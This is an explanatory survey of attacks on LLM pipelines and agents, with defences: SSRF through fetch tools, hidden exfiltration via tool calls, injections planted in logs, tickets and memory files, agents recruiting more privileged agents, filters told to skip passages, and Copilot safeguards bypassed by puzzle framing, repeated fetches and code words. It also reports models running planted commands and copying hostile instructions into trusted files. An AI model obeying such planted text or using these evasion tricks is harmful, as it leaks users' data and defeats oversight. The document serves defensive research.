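The researchers also attacked 51 live applications. They first had to find out which ones could run code, because a model without an interpreter may generate plausible but fake output. So they asked for results such as the hash of a random string, which a model is very unlikely to get right without running the calculation. They broke into 17 applications, 16 through code execution and one through its database. They could take lasting control of the server in 14 of the 17, and could get full administrator rights in 4 of those 14.

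The researchers looked for applications that were likely to use the vulnerable functions, so the one-third figure is not an estimate for LLM applications in general. The 34 failures also provide little evidence about defences, because thirteen of those applications malfunctioned, ten couldn't run code, and only two had protection around code execution that held.

The framework versions date from 2023 and 2024, so these particular vulnerabilities are out of date. Later researchers looked at more kinds of sink. AgentFuzz tests agents as they run, generating prompts and steering them towards dangerous functions. Its developers applied it to 20 agent applications. TaintP2X, described below, analyses source code instead, so it can cover thousands of projects.

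### Making a server fetch the attacker's address

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The server can often reach things that outsiders can't, such as an administration page that accepts requests only from the same machine. An LLM pipeline is exposed to this attack whenever a model can supply a web address to a tool that fetches pages.

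In their August 2026 study, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a deliberately vulnerable application called TicketOracle to test this. A chatbot answers questions about concerts using one tool, which fetches any address it receives. An administration service runs on the same machine, has no password and can list or delete users. The researchers tried five attacks, four of them typed directly into the chat:

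- Port probing makes the model contact a particular port on the server, so that the attacker can learn from the reply whether a program is listening there.
- In the data leak, the model fetches the list of users and repeats their details.
- The state change has the model fetch an address that deletes something, and report the result.
- The blind attack does the same through an address that returns an empty response.
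- In the indirect attack, the attacker plants an instruction in a concert review, and the model reads it when an innocent user asks about the concert.

They ran ten trials of each attack on seven models in April 2026. They tested the direct attacks below with an ordinary system prompt. They tested the indirect attack with both an ordinary prompt and a hardened one, which contained a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others. The numbers are successes out of ten.

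| Model | Port probing | Data leak | State change | Blind | Indirect, ordinary prompt | Indirect, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
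| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was the same in every row, so the differences come from the models. Five of the seven would delete data on request. An application that relied on one of the other two would be safe only until someone switched to a cheaper model or the provider changed the current model's behaviour.

With the hardened prompt, every direct attack failed on every model. But the list of permitted addresses was only text in the prompt, and the tool would still fetch any address. The planted review included a false notice that the list had changed and now included the administration page. This worked on Llama every time but failed on the other six models. It probably worked on Llama because the notice was worded as an update to the developer's rule and came from an address the rule allowed, whereas a direct request for a forbidden address plainly conflicts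 with the rule.

The researchers say that hardening made the attack on Llama more successful, raising its successes from 6 in 10 trials to all 10. The evidence for this is weak because they also added the fake update to the review for the hardened test, so both the attack and the defence changed. All ten trials also took place in one conversation, so early successes or refusals could influence later ones. Claude's refusals, for example, shrank from long explanations to almost single words. Even with independent trials, a gap this large between two groups of ten would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The study also doesn't report a direct attack that used the fake update, so the perfect record against direct attacks may partly reflect weaker attacks.

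The counts may also understate the danger. Except in the blind attack, a trial counted as a success only if the model both made the request and repeated the result to the user. If the model deleted a user but didn't report it, the trial would have counted as a failed attack.

### Harmful tool calls behind a harmless reply

Lan and colleagues at eBay studied calls that don't appear in the model's reply. Many assistants fetch a preview of any link a user mentions, including the title and a description that browsers don't normally show on the page. In the experiment, the user asked for a summary of a page whose hidden description contained an instruction to send a secret from the model's context to the attacker's server. The user would get an ordinary summary while the model sent the secret in a separate web request.

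The attack worked in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the text of the reply missed 95% of the successful attacks. So in roughly 85% of all runs, the assistant leaked the secret and the reply passed the check.

These rates are specific to a rather easy target. The researchers used one small open-weight model, Qwen2.5 7B, put the secret directly in its context and didn't filter the fetched text. A larger model might well ignore such a blunt instruction. But the failure of the output checks doesn't depend much on the model, since a check that reads only the final reply can't detect a request that doesn't appear there. A monitoring system has to record the tool calls.

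Even then, a monitor that inspects each request separately can miss a leak. Lan and colleagues had the agent split the secret across several requests, which cut the leakage visible in any single request by 73% and got past simple data-loss filters. Similarly, if a support desk's only safeguard on refunds were a limit on each payment, an attacker could ask for several small ones.

### Why taint tracking loses the trail

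Programmers have long had tools that look for paths from untrusted input to a sink. Taint tracking marks untrusted data as tainted where it enters the program, does the same to everything computed from it, and raises an alarm if tainted data reaches a sink without passing through code that makes it safe.

The tool often encounters functions whose code it can't examine, so it needs a summary of which inputs affect their output. A function that joins two strings is easy to summarize because both inputs end up in the result, but a model call has no fixed summary because the effect of its input depends on the prompt. *Crossing the NL/PL Divide* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by putting the same user text into three prompts. With a prompt for a French translation, the output keeps the text's whole meaning. With one for a sentiment rating from 1 to 5, the output is only a digit,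 and with one for Python code that answers the question, the text can influence the resulting program.

An ordinary taint-tracking tool without a rule for the model call may drop the mark on untrusted data there, and then it misses every attack in this section. If it marks all model output as untrusted, most of its alarms are false.

### Restoring the trail with TaintP2X

*TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) treats the model's output as the place where tainted data enters the program. The tool has a list of 97 functions that call a model, 49 from model providers and 48 from other libraries, and uses a language model to recognise wrappers that developers have written around these functions. It then follows the data forwards from those functions and backwards from 236 known sinks, looking for points where the two searches meet. Finally, a language model discards paths where an outsider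 can't influence the prompt or where the program already makes the output safe.

The researchers tested TaintP2X on 35 known vulnerabilities. It found 27, a recall of 77.1%, while LLMSmith found 17 and AgentFuzz found 7. Much of its lead over LLMSmith comes from covering more kinds of flaw. On the 22 cases of code injection, which LLMSmith was built for, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. AgentFuzz couldn't analyse many of the projects, but it found two vulnerabilities that TaintP2X missed, so it seems sensible to run both kinds of tool where possible.

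They then scanned 4,772 open-source projects and reported 101 paths from a model to a sink in 75 of them. Of these paths, 74 led to code or command execution, 15 to file operations and 9 to web requests. The researchers sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 when the paper appeared. Developers may not have answered the others, so 7 is a minimum.

Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct. He and colleagues don't state it for the full tool, but their counts give 78 correct alarms out of 114, or about 68%. Before the language model discarded any alarms, precision was 36% (95 out of 263). The model also discarded 17 real cases along with the false alarms. They list only 4 missed cases at the final stage and don't explain the other 13.

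### Labelling what survives a model call

Xu and colleagues try to supply the missing summary for each model call. They took 4,154 Python files that call models, had GPT-5.2 fill in plausible values for the variables in each prompt, and generated the replies. They labelled 9,083 pairs, each made up of an inserted value and the reply, by how the two were related. The 24 labels describe how much of the value's information survives in the reply, from exact wording down to nothing, and whether the reply is prose, structured data or something executable. About 15% of the values had no visible effect on the reply, for instance because the model ignored them or refused the request.

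To test whether the labels help find vulnerabilities, the researchers used 62 files that contained a sink. Manual review confirmed that 22 were vulnerable. Three reviewers also examined 353 pairs of a prompt variable and a sink, and decided that an attacker who controlled the variable could influence what reached the sink in 110 of them.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all model output as tainted | 31.2% | 100% |
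| Use the labels alone | 34.6% | 98.2% |
| Ask a model to read the code, without labels | 75.9% | 80.0% |
| Ask a model to read the code and labels together | 89.7% | 70.9% |
| Filter with the labels, then ask a model to read the code | 98.0% | 87.3% |

The last method raised only 2 false alarms and missed 14 real cases. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 92.3%. The researchers attribute this performance to asking separately whether the model uses a value and whether its output reaches the sink.

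The labels contributed less than this suggests. They removed 41 of the 353 combinations, 2 of them wrongly, and left 204 false alarms. The second step, which asked Claude Opus 4.6 a short question about the code, then removed all but 2 of those false alarms. That question differed from the one in the code-only method, and the researchers didn't test it without the labels. So the gain from 75.9% to 98.0% may come mostly from a better question.

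Using the labels for security is also a problem because the values that GPT-5.2 filled in were ordinary. A model that ignores an ordinary value might obey a hostile one in the same position, so a label of "ignored" can't guarantee that an attack would fail. The labels seem more useful for deciding which paths to examine first. In the test files, a value that shaped generated code reached a sink in 95.2% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a value that the model summarised.

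The method also gave the right answer before and after the fixes for six prompt-injection problems in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework written in TypeScript. This is encouraging because the main test used only Python, but six cases are too few to establish an error rate.

### The share of recorded vulnerabilities

Few publicly recorded vulnerabilities in LLM systems come from unvalidated model output. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classified 529 vulnerabilities in 77 open-source projects used to build and run LLM systems. Only 24 of them (4.5%) came from a failure to validate model output. In all, 98 were specific to LLMs, and the rest were traditional problems such as poor access control.

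So a team that focuses on prompt injection but neglects framework updates has its priorities wrong. But the 4.5% is a share of flaws in popular shared components. The code that connects a model to one retailer's payment service is private, and a flaw in it would rarely get a public entry. It is also where developers, who may not have a security team, make most decisions about a pipeline's sinks. The retailer therefore can't use the figure to estimate how likely its own support desk is to have this flaw.

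### Validating arguments

The most reliable defense against these attacks is code that treats the model's output as untrusted input and checks it just before using it in a query, command or API call. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian consider such checks the most important protection because they work however the model behaves.

For a refund, the program can confirm that the customer placed the order, that the order contains the item and that nobody has already refunded it. It can then look up the price and send the money to the original card. A hijacked model could still approve a refund for a kettle that works, because the arguments would be valid and checking them can't establish whether the kettle is faulty. But the loss would be limited to the price of something the customer had bought.

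Queries that a model writes need different checks. The program can parse the query, reject anything except reads from permitted tables, and run it through a database account that cannot change data. This would stop a deletion but allow a query that reads every customer's address from a permitted table. To prevent that, the database has to limit the account to the current customer's rows. A ready-made product may not cover the sink in question. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian looked through the validators offered by Guardrails AI, a framework for checking model input and output, and found only one that directly applied to their attack classes. That validator was for database queries.

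A check also has to examine the value in the form the sink will use. He and colleagues found this failure in gpt-engineer, a program that lets a model edit code files. It checked that each file path began with the permitted folder, but such a path can still contain steps back up to a parent folder. The operating system followed those steps, and the researchers wrote a file outside the permitted folder. Resolving the path to its final form before the check would have prevented this. A filter should check text after normalisation for the same reason.

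### Allow-lists

An allow-list permits only named commands, functions or destinations. A blocklist forbids named ones, and is much weaker because the developer has to think of everything dangerous. AnyNode, an add-on for the visual workflow program ComfyUI, ran Python code from a model after checking it against a list of forbidden functions. Researchers got past this check by having the model write a file using a function that wasn't on the list (He et al.).

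For web requests, the best allow-list doesn't let the model write addresses at all. In TicketOracle, the model could supply a concert's identifier, and ordinary code could check it and build the address. If a tool must accept addresses, the code has to check the final destination against the list, because a permitted site may redirect the request and a harmless-looking name may lead to an internal machine. The network can enforce the same restriction separately by blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones. The administration service should also require a login, in case a request still reaches it.

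Lan and colleagues report that limiting the permitted domains and checking redirects worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. A list of permitted domains also stops an attacker from sending a secret out in small pieces, a method that gets past filters that check one request at a time. But it can't stop a leak through a permitted site where the attacker can read what others post. It also restricts only where a request goes, so a harmful request to an approved address, such as a wrongful refund sent to the payment service, gets through.

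### Sandboxes

A pipeline that has to run model-written code can do so in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can reach. The protection depends heavily on how developers build the sandbox. PandasAI, a framework for asking questions about tables, had its own sandbox that restricted keywords and functions. Liu and colleagues escaped it by using built-in Python features to reach the forbidden functions indirectly. They also had to make the model ignore the framework's instructions, and neither technique worked alone.

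A stronger sandbox isolates the whole process from the rest of the server. AutoGPT, an early agent program, ran each piece of code in a separate container, which blocked LLMSmith's attacks. Other researchers had already found a way out by overwriting the file that configured the containers. This was a mistake in the setup, because code in a sandbox shouldn't be able to write to the files that control it. Two of the live applications in LLMSmith's tests avoided the risk to the server by running the code in the user's browser, which is slow to load and supports fewer software libraries.

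Even a perfect sandbox protects only what is outside it. If the program gives the code a table of customer records, the code can read all of them and, if the sandbox has internet access, send them elsewhere. It can also return a false result that the next stage accepts. For the support desk, it would be useful to run the software that opens PDFs in a sandbox, but this would do little to prevent a wrongful refund, because a refund has to take effect in the real payment system.

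## Secondary injection: instructions that take effect at a later stage

A model may request a refund because of an instruction that entered the pipeline weeks earlier, in a different customer's complaint. Checking the request doesn't reveal why the model made it.

Web developers have a version of this problem called second-order SQL injection (SQL is the language that programs use to query most databases). Suppose a customer registers under a name that contains a fragment of SQL. The registration page uses a parameterised query, so the database stores the name as plain text without running the fragment. A month later, a reporting program reads the name back and pastes it into a new query, and the database runs the fragment. The program's developer trusted the name because it came from the company's own database.

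Developers of LLM pipelines can make the same mistake by treating an incoming email with suspicion but letting a model read the resulting summary, ticket or log as if they had written it. For SQL, the fix is to use a parameterised query in the reporting program too, so that the stored name can do no harm there. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because models have no built-in way to separate instructions from data.

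The comparison also fails because a database returns the stored name unchanged, whereas a model call may drop, shorten or reword hostile text. These changes make the attack less reliable, but they also mean the text that takes effect may not match anything a filter checked at the start.

### From one model call to the next

An attacker who wants an undeserved refund could write an invoice that makes the support desk's first model call include a false approval or an instruction in its summary. The main call then receives it in the first call's wording, with no sign that it came from the invoice. Accidental errors also reach the main call through the summary, but an attacker can choose what error to introduce.

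Donato Capitella's *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks* demonstrates this on a fitness application that the security company WithSecure built as an example. The application links four calls to GPT-4o. The first rewrites the user's request more clearly, the second decides which part of the application should handle it, the third writes a workout plan in JSON, and the fourth describes the plan in prose.

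Common injection prompts seemed to fail. In one test, the rewriting call followed the attacker's instructions and wrote malicious code, but the next stage required JSON, so the application stopped with an error. A tester who saw only the error would have recorded a failed attack, even though the attacker had controlled the first call. Such errors can also help defenders. David C recommends watching for failed tool and API calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

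Capitella then wrote one prompt with nested instructions, so that each call set up the attack on the next. The JSON stage should have stopped it, because the plan was supposed to contain only whole numbers for exercises, sets and repetitions. But the instructions made the model add an extra text field, and the application didn't reject it. The last call read that field and replaced the workout description with the attacker's words.

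Capitella reports no success rates and knew how every stage worked, which an attacker emailing an invoice would not. But the experiment suggests that checking fields is a good way to stop such an attack. If the application had rejected unknown fields, as Capitella recommends, the injected sentence could not have reached the last call, because the permitted fields held only whole numbers.

The support desk could similarly replace its free-text summary with an order number, an item and a fault from a fixed list. But a narrow handover can also lose information that later stages need, as it did in the experiments by Bu and colleagues.

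### Text that waits in tickets and logs

A hostile instruction can also remain in one of the support desk's saved tickets until retrieval fetches it for another customer's complaint. A dishonest seller could use such a ticket to make the desk reject complaints about its kettles. The planted concert review in TicketOracle also remained stored until retrieval fetched it for another user.

Logs are a less obvious place to store injected text. When an application fails, it often copies the user's input into an error message, so anyone who can cause an error may be able to put text in the log. A model that later investigates the fault reads that text. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested how often such models run commands planted by an attacker.

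The benchmark has 42 pieces of log text, including 32 attacks and 10 harmless controls. They cover five kinds of Amazon cloud records: application logs, error reports, software build output, audit events and logs from small on-demand functions. Some attacks are crude, while others look like routine repair instructions and cite fake company procedures.

Shah tested eight models five times on each text, under three prompts. The "active" prompt allowed the model to investigate and fix problems, the "passive" one instructed it to report its findings without fixing anything, and the "encouraged" one instructed it to fix problems directly. The test software intercepted the commands, so none ran. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model issued the exact planted command or any dangerous command.

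| Model | Planted command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Dangerous command on harmless logs, active | Planted command, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 44 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0 | 0 |
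| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 18 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 19.4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus issued dangerous commands about as often on the harmless logs as on the hostile ones, so its 15.6% rate isn't evidence that the attacks made it more dangerous overall, although it did copy the planted command in 8.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet never copied a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless-log trials, so the hostile text probably influenced it. It also identified an injection in 71.9% of the attack trials, so noticing an attack doesn't guarantee a safe response.

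The passive prompt nearly eliminated the attack for every model except Llama. It also stopped the models from doing half of their job. A company that wants only a report would do better to remove the tools that can make changes. Shah gives results for the encouraged prompt only on the controls and on six attacks that tried to run outside code. On those attacks, the encouraged prompt raised GPT-4o's successes from 22 to 28 out of 30 but lowered Llama's from 29 to 19.

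Among commercial filters, Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one of the 32 attacks in the logs, and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool results. Shah reports that the filters detected the same attacks without the log formatting, but gives no counts for that test. The timestamps and error codes apparently made the instructions look like ordinary operations text.

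These rates don't show how often real debugging tools would fail, because one person wrote all the attacks and the agent could issue any command. However, the results are evidence that a model can treat a log entry as authoritative. Devstral's stated reason for one planted command was that the logs documented it as the solution.

### Memory across sessions

Many assistants save information about a user and add it to the context of later conversations. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) tests what a single hostile email can do through such a memory. In the simulation, a user asks an assistant to read the inbox, and the assistant saves an instruction from the attacker's email without any visible sign. After up to 100 ordinary sessions, the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as taxes or health, and the saved instruction makes the assistant email the user's message to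 the attacker.

The researchers used an automated search to write the emails, revising each for up to 40 rounds against a practice version of the assistant. They then tested the emails on new conversations. After 100 ordinary sessions, the attack succeeded 80% to 100% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and 15% to 85% of the time on GPT-5-mini. These rates apply to an attacker who knows the assistant's prompt, memory system and tools. Success also varied a lot with the order of the ordinary sessions.

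Saving text from an email to memory can defeat defences that work on incoming email, because it changes where the text appears to come from. The email reaches the model as a tool result, which many defences treat as untrusted, but the saved memory comes back in the system prompt, which models learn to trust.

*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studied two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that keep their memory in ordinary text files. In informal attempts, the researchers found it difficult to make these agents overwrite their memory files with outside text. The email assistant was probably easier to attack because most versions of its memory saved conversations automatically, whereas a coding agent has to decide to edit a file. The attack emails had also gone through many rounds of optimisation.

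Gadgil and colleagues therefore put the hostile instructions in the files themselves and ran ten trials of each attack. Claude Opus 4.7 never followed an instruction to write code that exposed the user's private key, while Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it eight times. But in nine trials Opus installed an outdated package with known security flaws, perhaps because that looked like an ordinary project requirement.

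The instructions could also spread or survive after the first session. When the researchers repeated the private-key attack on Haiku in a later session, the attack's success rate rose from 60% to 100%, which they attribute to the model finding the harmful code it had already written. Opus refused in every session but always left the instruction in the file, where a weaker model could follow it later. GPT-5.2 didn't install the outdated package, but it moved the instruction to install it into the most trusted file in the workspace.

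Ten trials are too few to estimate rates precisely, but they show that a model can refuse an instruction without removing it. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that truncation, summarisation and search ranking in memory systems don't reliably remove hostile text either.

### Agents that recruit other agents

An instruction can also gain authority when one agent passes work to another. ServiceNow sells software for managing IT tickets and other company records, and its Now Assist agents can recruit one another when they can't finish a task alone. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni used this to read a ticket that he had no permission to open:

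1. Costello created a user who could write tickets but not read other people's, and as that user wrote a ticket with an instruction in its description.
2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent could only read and summarise.
3. The instruction told it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.
4. It recruited an agent that could read and change records, which made the copy.
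5. The low-privileged user opened the original ticket and read the restricted text.

ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello gave a user administrator rights and emailed data out of the system. The agents ran with the privileges of the person who started the task, so when an administrator started one, the agents followed a low-privileged user's instructions with administrator privileges.

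ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were working as intended, and updated its documentation. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the finding that November, Costello described the problem as "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, agents on the same channel joined the same team and could discover one another. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but companies can follow its main advice without buying it, by requiring human approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different duties on separate teams.

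David C describes a more general rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent reading the low-privileged user's ticket could not have opened the restricted one.

### Demonstrations and recorded attacks

Researchers staged all of these attacks, but Microsoft (2026) found evidence of outsiders planting instructions in memory. It examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The links were typically behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

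All of the companies were real businesses, so this is closer to spam than to theft. The figures include attempts whether or not they succeeded. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot. Gadgil and colleagues cite a more hostile campaign, documented by the security company Snyk, in which malicious add-ons altered agents' memory files.

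### Attacks on the filter

A filter built from a language model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can address instructions to it. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to mark every instruction in an email. The email included an instruction that any model looking for instructions should skip certain passages. GPT-4 marked nothing, so the whole attack would have reached the main model.

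That is a single example, and a filter can also fail by missing an attack. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) compares three filters placed before a chain in which one model writes questions about a document and another answers them. PromptArmor, the only filter that asks a language model to find injections, did worst. With it in place, models still followed 66.3% of the injections on average. This result doesn't show whether the attacks misled PromptArmor or it overlooked them.

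CommandSans tries to avoid the problem by using a model that can't follow instructions. The model is a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a small model that labels tokens but doesn't write replies. It flags the tokens in a tool result that it classifies as part of an instruction to an AI system, and the program deletes them. Requests to humans are supposed to stay, so an email that asks its reader to pay a bill should remain intact.

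The researchers trained one version on 4,000 ordinary examples labeled by GPT-4, with no deliberate attacks. They trained an extended version on simulated attacks as well, with random characters inserted into some of the text. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks on five test sets.

| Test set | No defence | CommandSans | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, with GPT-4o | 34.7 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
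| BIPIA, with GPT-4o | 57.1 | 13.8 | 26.5 |
| InjecAgent, with GPT-4 | 46.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Agent Security Bench, with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| SEP | 68.3 | 8.8 | 5.7 |

The two right-hand figures for Agent Security Bench are estimates based on whether the filter removed the injection, rather than on what the main model did. The extra training made the filter worse on BIPIA, which places instructions in emails, tables, news and code. CommandSans gave almost no protection on BIPIA's programming questions (35.0% against 35.5%), because it removed the instructions but left malicious code behind.

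The CommandSans paper reports no significant loss of usefulness on AgentDojo. That seems too generous for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose completion rate on tasks without an attack fell from 79.4% to 68.0% with CommandSans, a loss of about 11 tasks out of 97. GPT-4o's rate rose slightly. A filter that blocked the whole of any suspicious tool result stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but GPT-4o then completed only 7.2% of tasks.

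People also tried to get past CommandSans by hand. They knew how the email agent worked and could see which words the filter had deleted, but they didn't have the trained model's weights. Their success rate was 34.4% without the filter and 2.8% with it. They got past the filter by putting punctuation inside key words and, in one of 360 submissions, by presenting the instruction as a compliance rule. The extended version reduced the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers trained it after the challenge, so the attackers could not adapt to it.

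So an attacker can't persuade a labelling model to stop filtering, but can still disguise the injected instruction. *PISanitizer* (2025) instead lets a model follow any instruction in the text, measures which tokens the model pays most attention to while doing so, and removes them. This would also expose an instruction to ignore the filter, because the model would follow that too. The paper reports attack success rates near zero, even for attacks designed to defeat this filter.

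### Checking every input at the entrance

LogJack provides some support for the convenient approach of checking every input once, on arrival, and trusting everything after that. The filters missed attacks inside a log that they recognised when the attacks appeared alone, so checking the user's input before the application wrote it to the log might have worked better than checking the finished log.

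But the developer of a web form has no obvious reason to run an injection filter on a username. No model reads the form, and the model that reads the error log may be added a year later. Even a developer who did check the username wouldn't know which tools that later model would have, and a sentence that is harmless when a chatbot reads it can be dangerous when the reader is an agent that repairs servers. A filter on incoming text also can't catch an instruction that becomes readable only when a later tool decodes it, or inspect text that a model hasn't written yet, such as the extra JSON field in the fitness application.

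A pipeline may also read stored text many times, so a planted passage that rarely works on any one reading may still work eventually, like an attack that someone can resend. A single miss by the checks on arrival can therefore matter for a long time. Those checks are still worth having, but they don't justify trusting whatever is in storage.

### Provenance labels on stored text

A provenance label records where a piece of text came from. To be useful after a model call, the label has to pass to the output. A simple rule gives each output $y$ the lowest trust level $\ell$ of any input $x_i$ that the model read:

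$$\ell(y)=\min_i \ell(x_i)$$

A summary of a hostile invoice then stays untrusted, however official it sounds, and so does the ticket that contains it. When a later stage retrieves the ticket, ordinary code can limit what the model may do without having to recognise the attack, as a filter must.

Das and colleagues tested this on their email assistant. In the strictest version, a session that reads the inbox or an untrusted memory can't send email. They compared it with three simpler rules: save only the user's own words, save nothing after reading untrusted material, or limit each memory to 80 characters. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each cell shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, then the average percentage of ordinary tasks completed.

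| Rule | List of facts | Automatically extracted facts | Searchable history | Recent conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 74 | 80 / 94 | 85 / 99 | 100 / 86 |
| User's words only | not tested | 10 / 76 | 5 / 89 | 5 / 75 |
| No saving after untrusted input | 0 / 54 | 5 / 66 | 5 / 71 | 0 / 57 |
| 80 characters | 85 / 59 | 20 / 79 | 30 / 89 | not tested |
| Provenance labels | 0 / 51 | 0 / 65 | 0 / 71 | 0 / 57 |

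Labels stopped every attack, but they made some ordinary tasks impossible, such as reading an email and then replying to it. Saving only the user's words seems a better compromise for the searchable history, where it let 5% of attacks through and kept most tasks working. In the same tests, 5% of attacks also succeeded against an assistant with no memory, so small differences near zero may not mean much.

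The strict rule would prevent the support desk from issuing any refunds, because every complaint is untrusted. A more detailed label could record which customer wrote each piece of text. If the context contained only the current customer's words and staff policy, the program could allow a refund on that customer's order after its usual checks. If retrieval had added another customer's ticket, the refund would wait for a member of staff. This label could help even without an attacker, since shared memory can contaminate other users' results by accident (*PerMIT*, 2026).

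Labels fail when the program gets the source wrong. The text in a prefilled link like those Microsoft found arrives as the user's own message, so a rule that saves only the user's words would save the advertisement too. The strict rule's guarantee also holds only if untrusted text never loses its label. When GPT-5.2 moved a hostile instruction into a more trusted file, a system that labelled only whole files by their original author would have lost track of the instruction.

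Labels would also make it easier to clean up after an attack. If staff discovered that an invoice was hostile, they could search for every summary, ticket and memory derived from it. Without labels, they might delete the invoice but leave copies of its instruction that later searches could retrieve.

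## Reflection: attacker text and private data sent back out in the reply

Deleting every copy of a hostile instruction doesn't recover data the pipeline has already sent out. An attacker who plants text in the support desk often needs a way to get data back, and the reply can provide one.

Websites had a version of this problem, called reflected cross-site scripting, long before language models. Suppose a customer searches the retailer's site for "kettel" and gets a page that reads "No results for kettel". The page's address contains the search term, so anyone can make a link with a term of their choice. An attacker could put a short program in the search term and send the link to a customer. If the customer opens the link and the site copies the term into the page unchanged, the customer's browser runs the program as though the retailer had written it, with access to the customer's signed-in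 account.

The standard defence is output encoding, in which the site replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML before it displays the term. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser shows as `<` instead of treating it as the start of a tag. Some security tools also check whether a suspicious string from a request appears in the page. If it does, the site has probably reflected it.

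That comparison fails when the model rewrites the attacker's text. An attacker can describe a tag in words and have the model write it, so the tag never appears in the input. The input can also be encoded. Willison (2025), in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes an attack by Zenity Labs in which a support ticket contained an instruction in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. The coding assistant Cursor decoded it and, at least some of the time, sent a login token to an outside address. Zenity Labs called the token an "apple" in the instruction because models often refuse requests to steal keys.

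Private data can change form in the same way. In base64, "kettle" is "a2V0dGxl", so a filter that searches the reply for a customer's address would miss a base64 copy of it. Output encoding doesn't have this weakness, because it acts on the final characters, wherever they came from.

In LLM pipelines, reflection takes four main forms. A link can fill in the victim's prompt. The victim's browser can render part of a reply as active content, or as an image whose address contains private data. A reply can expose the pipeline's internal data. And an attacker can make a service send traffic to somebody else's website.

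### Links that fill in the victim's prompt

Many assistants accept a prompt as part of a web address, usually in a field labelled `q`. Anyone can write such a link, and it looks trustworthy because it leads to the assistant's genuine website. In *Reprompt* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis used one against Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The victim only had to click the link for Copilot to run the attacker's prompt in the victim's signed-in session.

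An attack through a prefilled prompt link resembles cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which one website makes a visitor's browser submit a request to another site where the visitor is signed in. Websites usually prevent it by requiring a secret value that only their own pages contain. Prefilled prompts can't easily use this check, because the feature is meant to let outsiders write the link.

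Copilot had two safeguards against sending private data out. It usually fetched a web address only when given a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address first. The researchers got past the first safeguard by presenting the request as a puzzle. The data removal applied only to the first fetch, so they added an instruction to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret, Copilot removed the secret on the first attempt and included it in the address on the second.

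The attacker's server could then answer each fetch with another instruction. In the demonstration, the server requested the time, then the user's location, other information about the user and a summary of the last conversation. Someone who inspected the original link could not tell what data the attack would take, and the exchange continued even if the victim closed the tab. Varonis doesn't give success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

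According to Varonis, Microsoft confirmed that it had patched the flaw by January 2026, and the flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. But Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June, describes a similar attack on that version's search function. The researchers were surprised that a prefilled link still worked there.

A third attack, in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), targeted Copilot Personal again. This time, the `q` field only filled in the prompt, and the user had to press Enter to run it. But a second, undocumented field made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. The researchers learned of this field from Copilot's output, which included its name in an explanation of why prompts couldn't run automatically. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on August 18, 2026. Varonis had seen no evidence that anyone exploited it.

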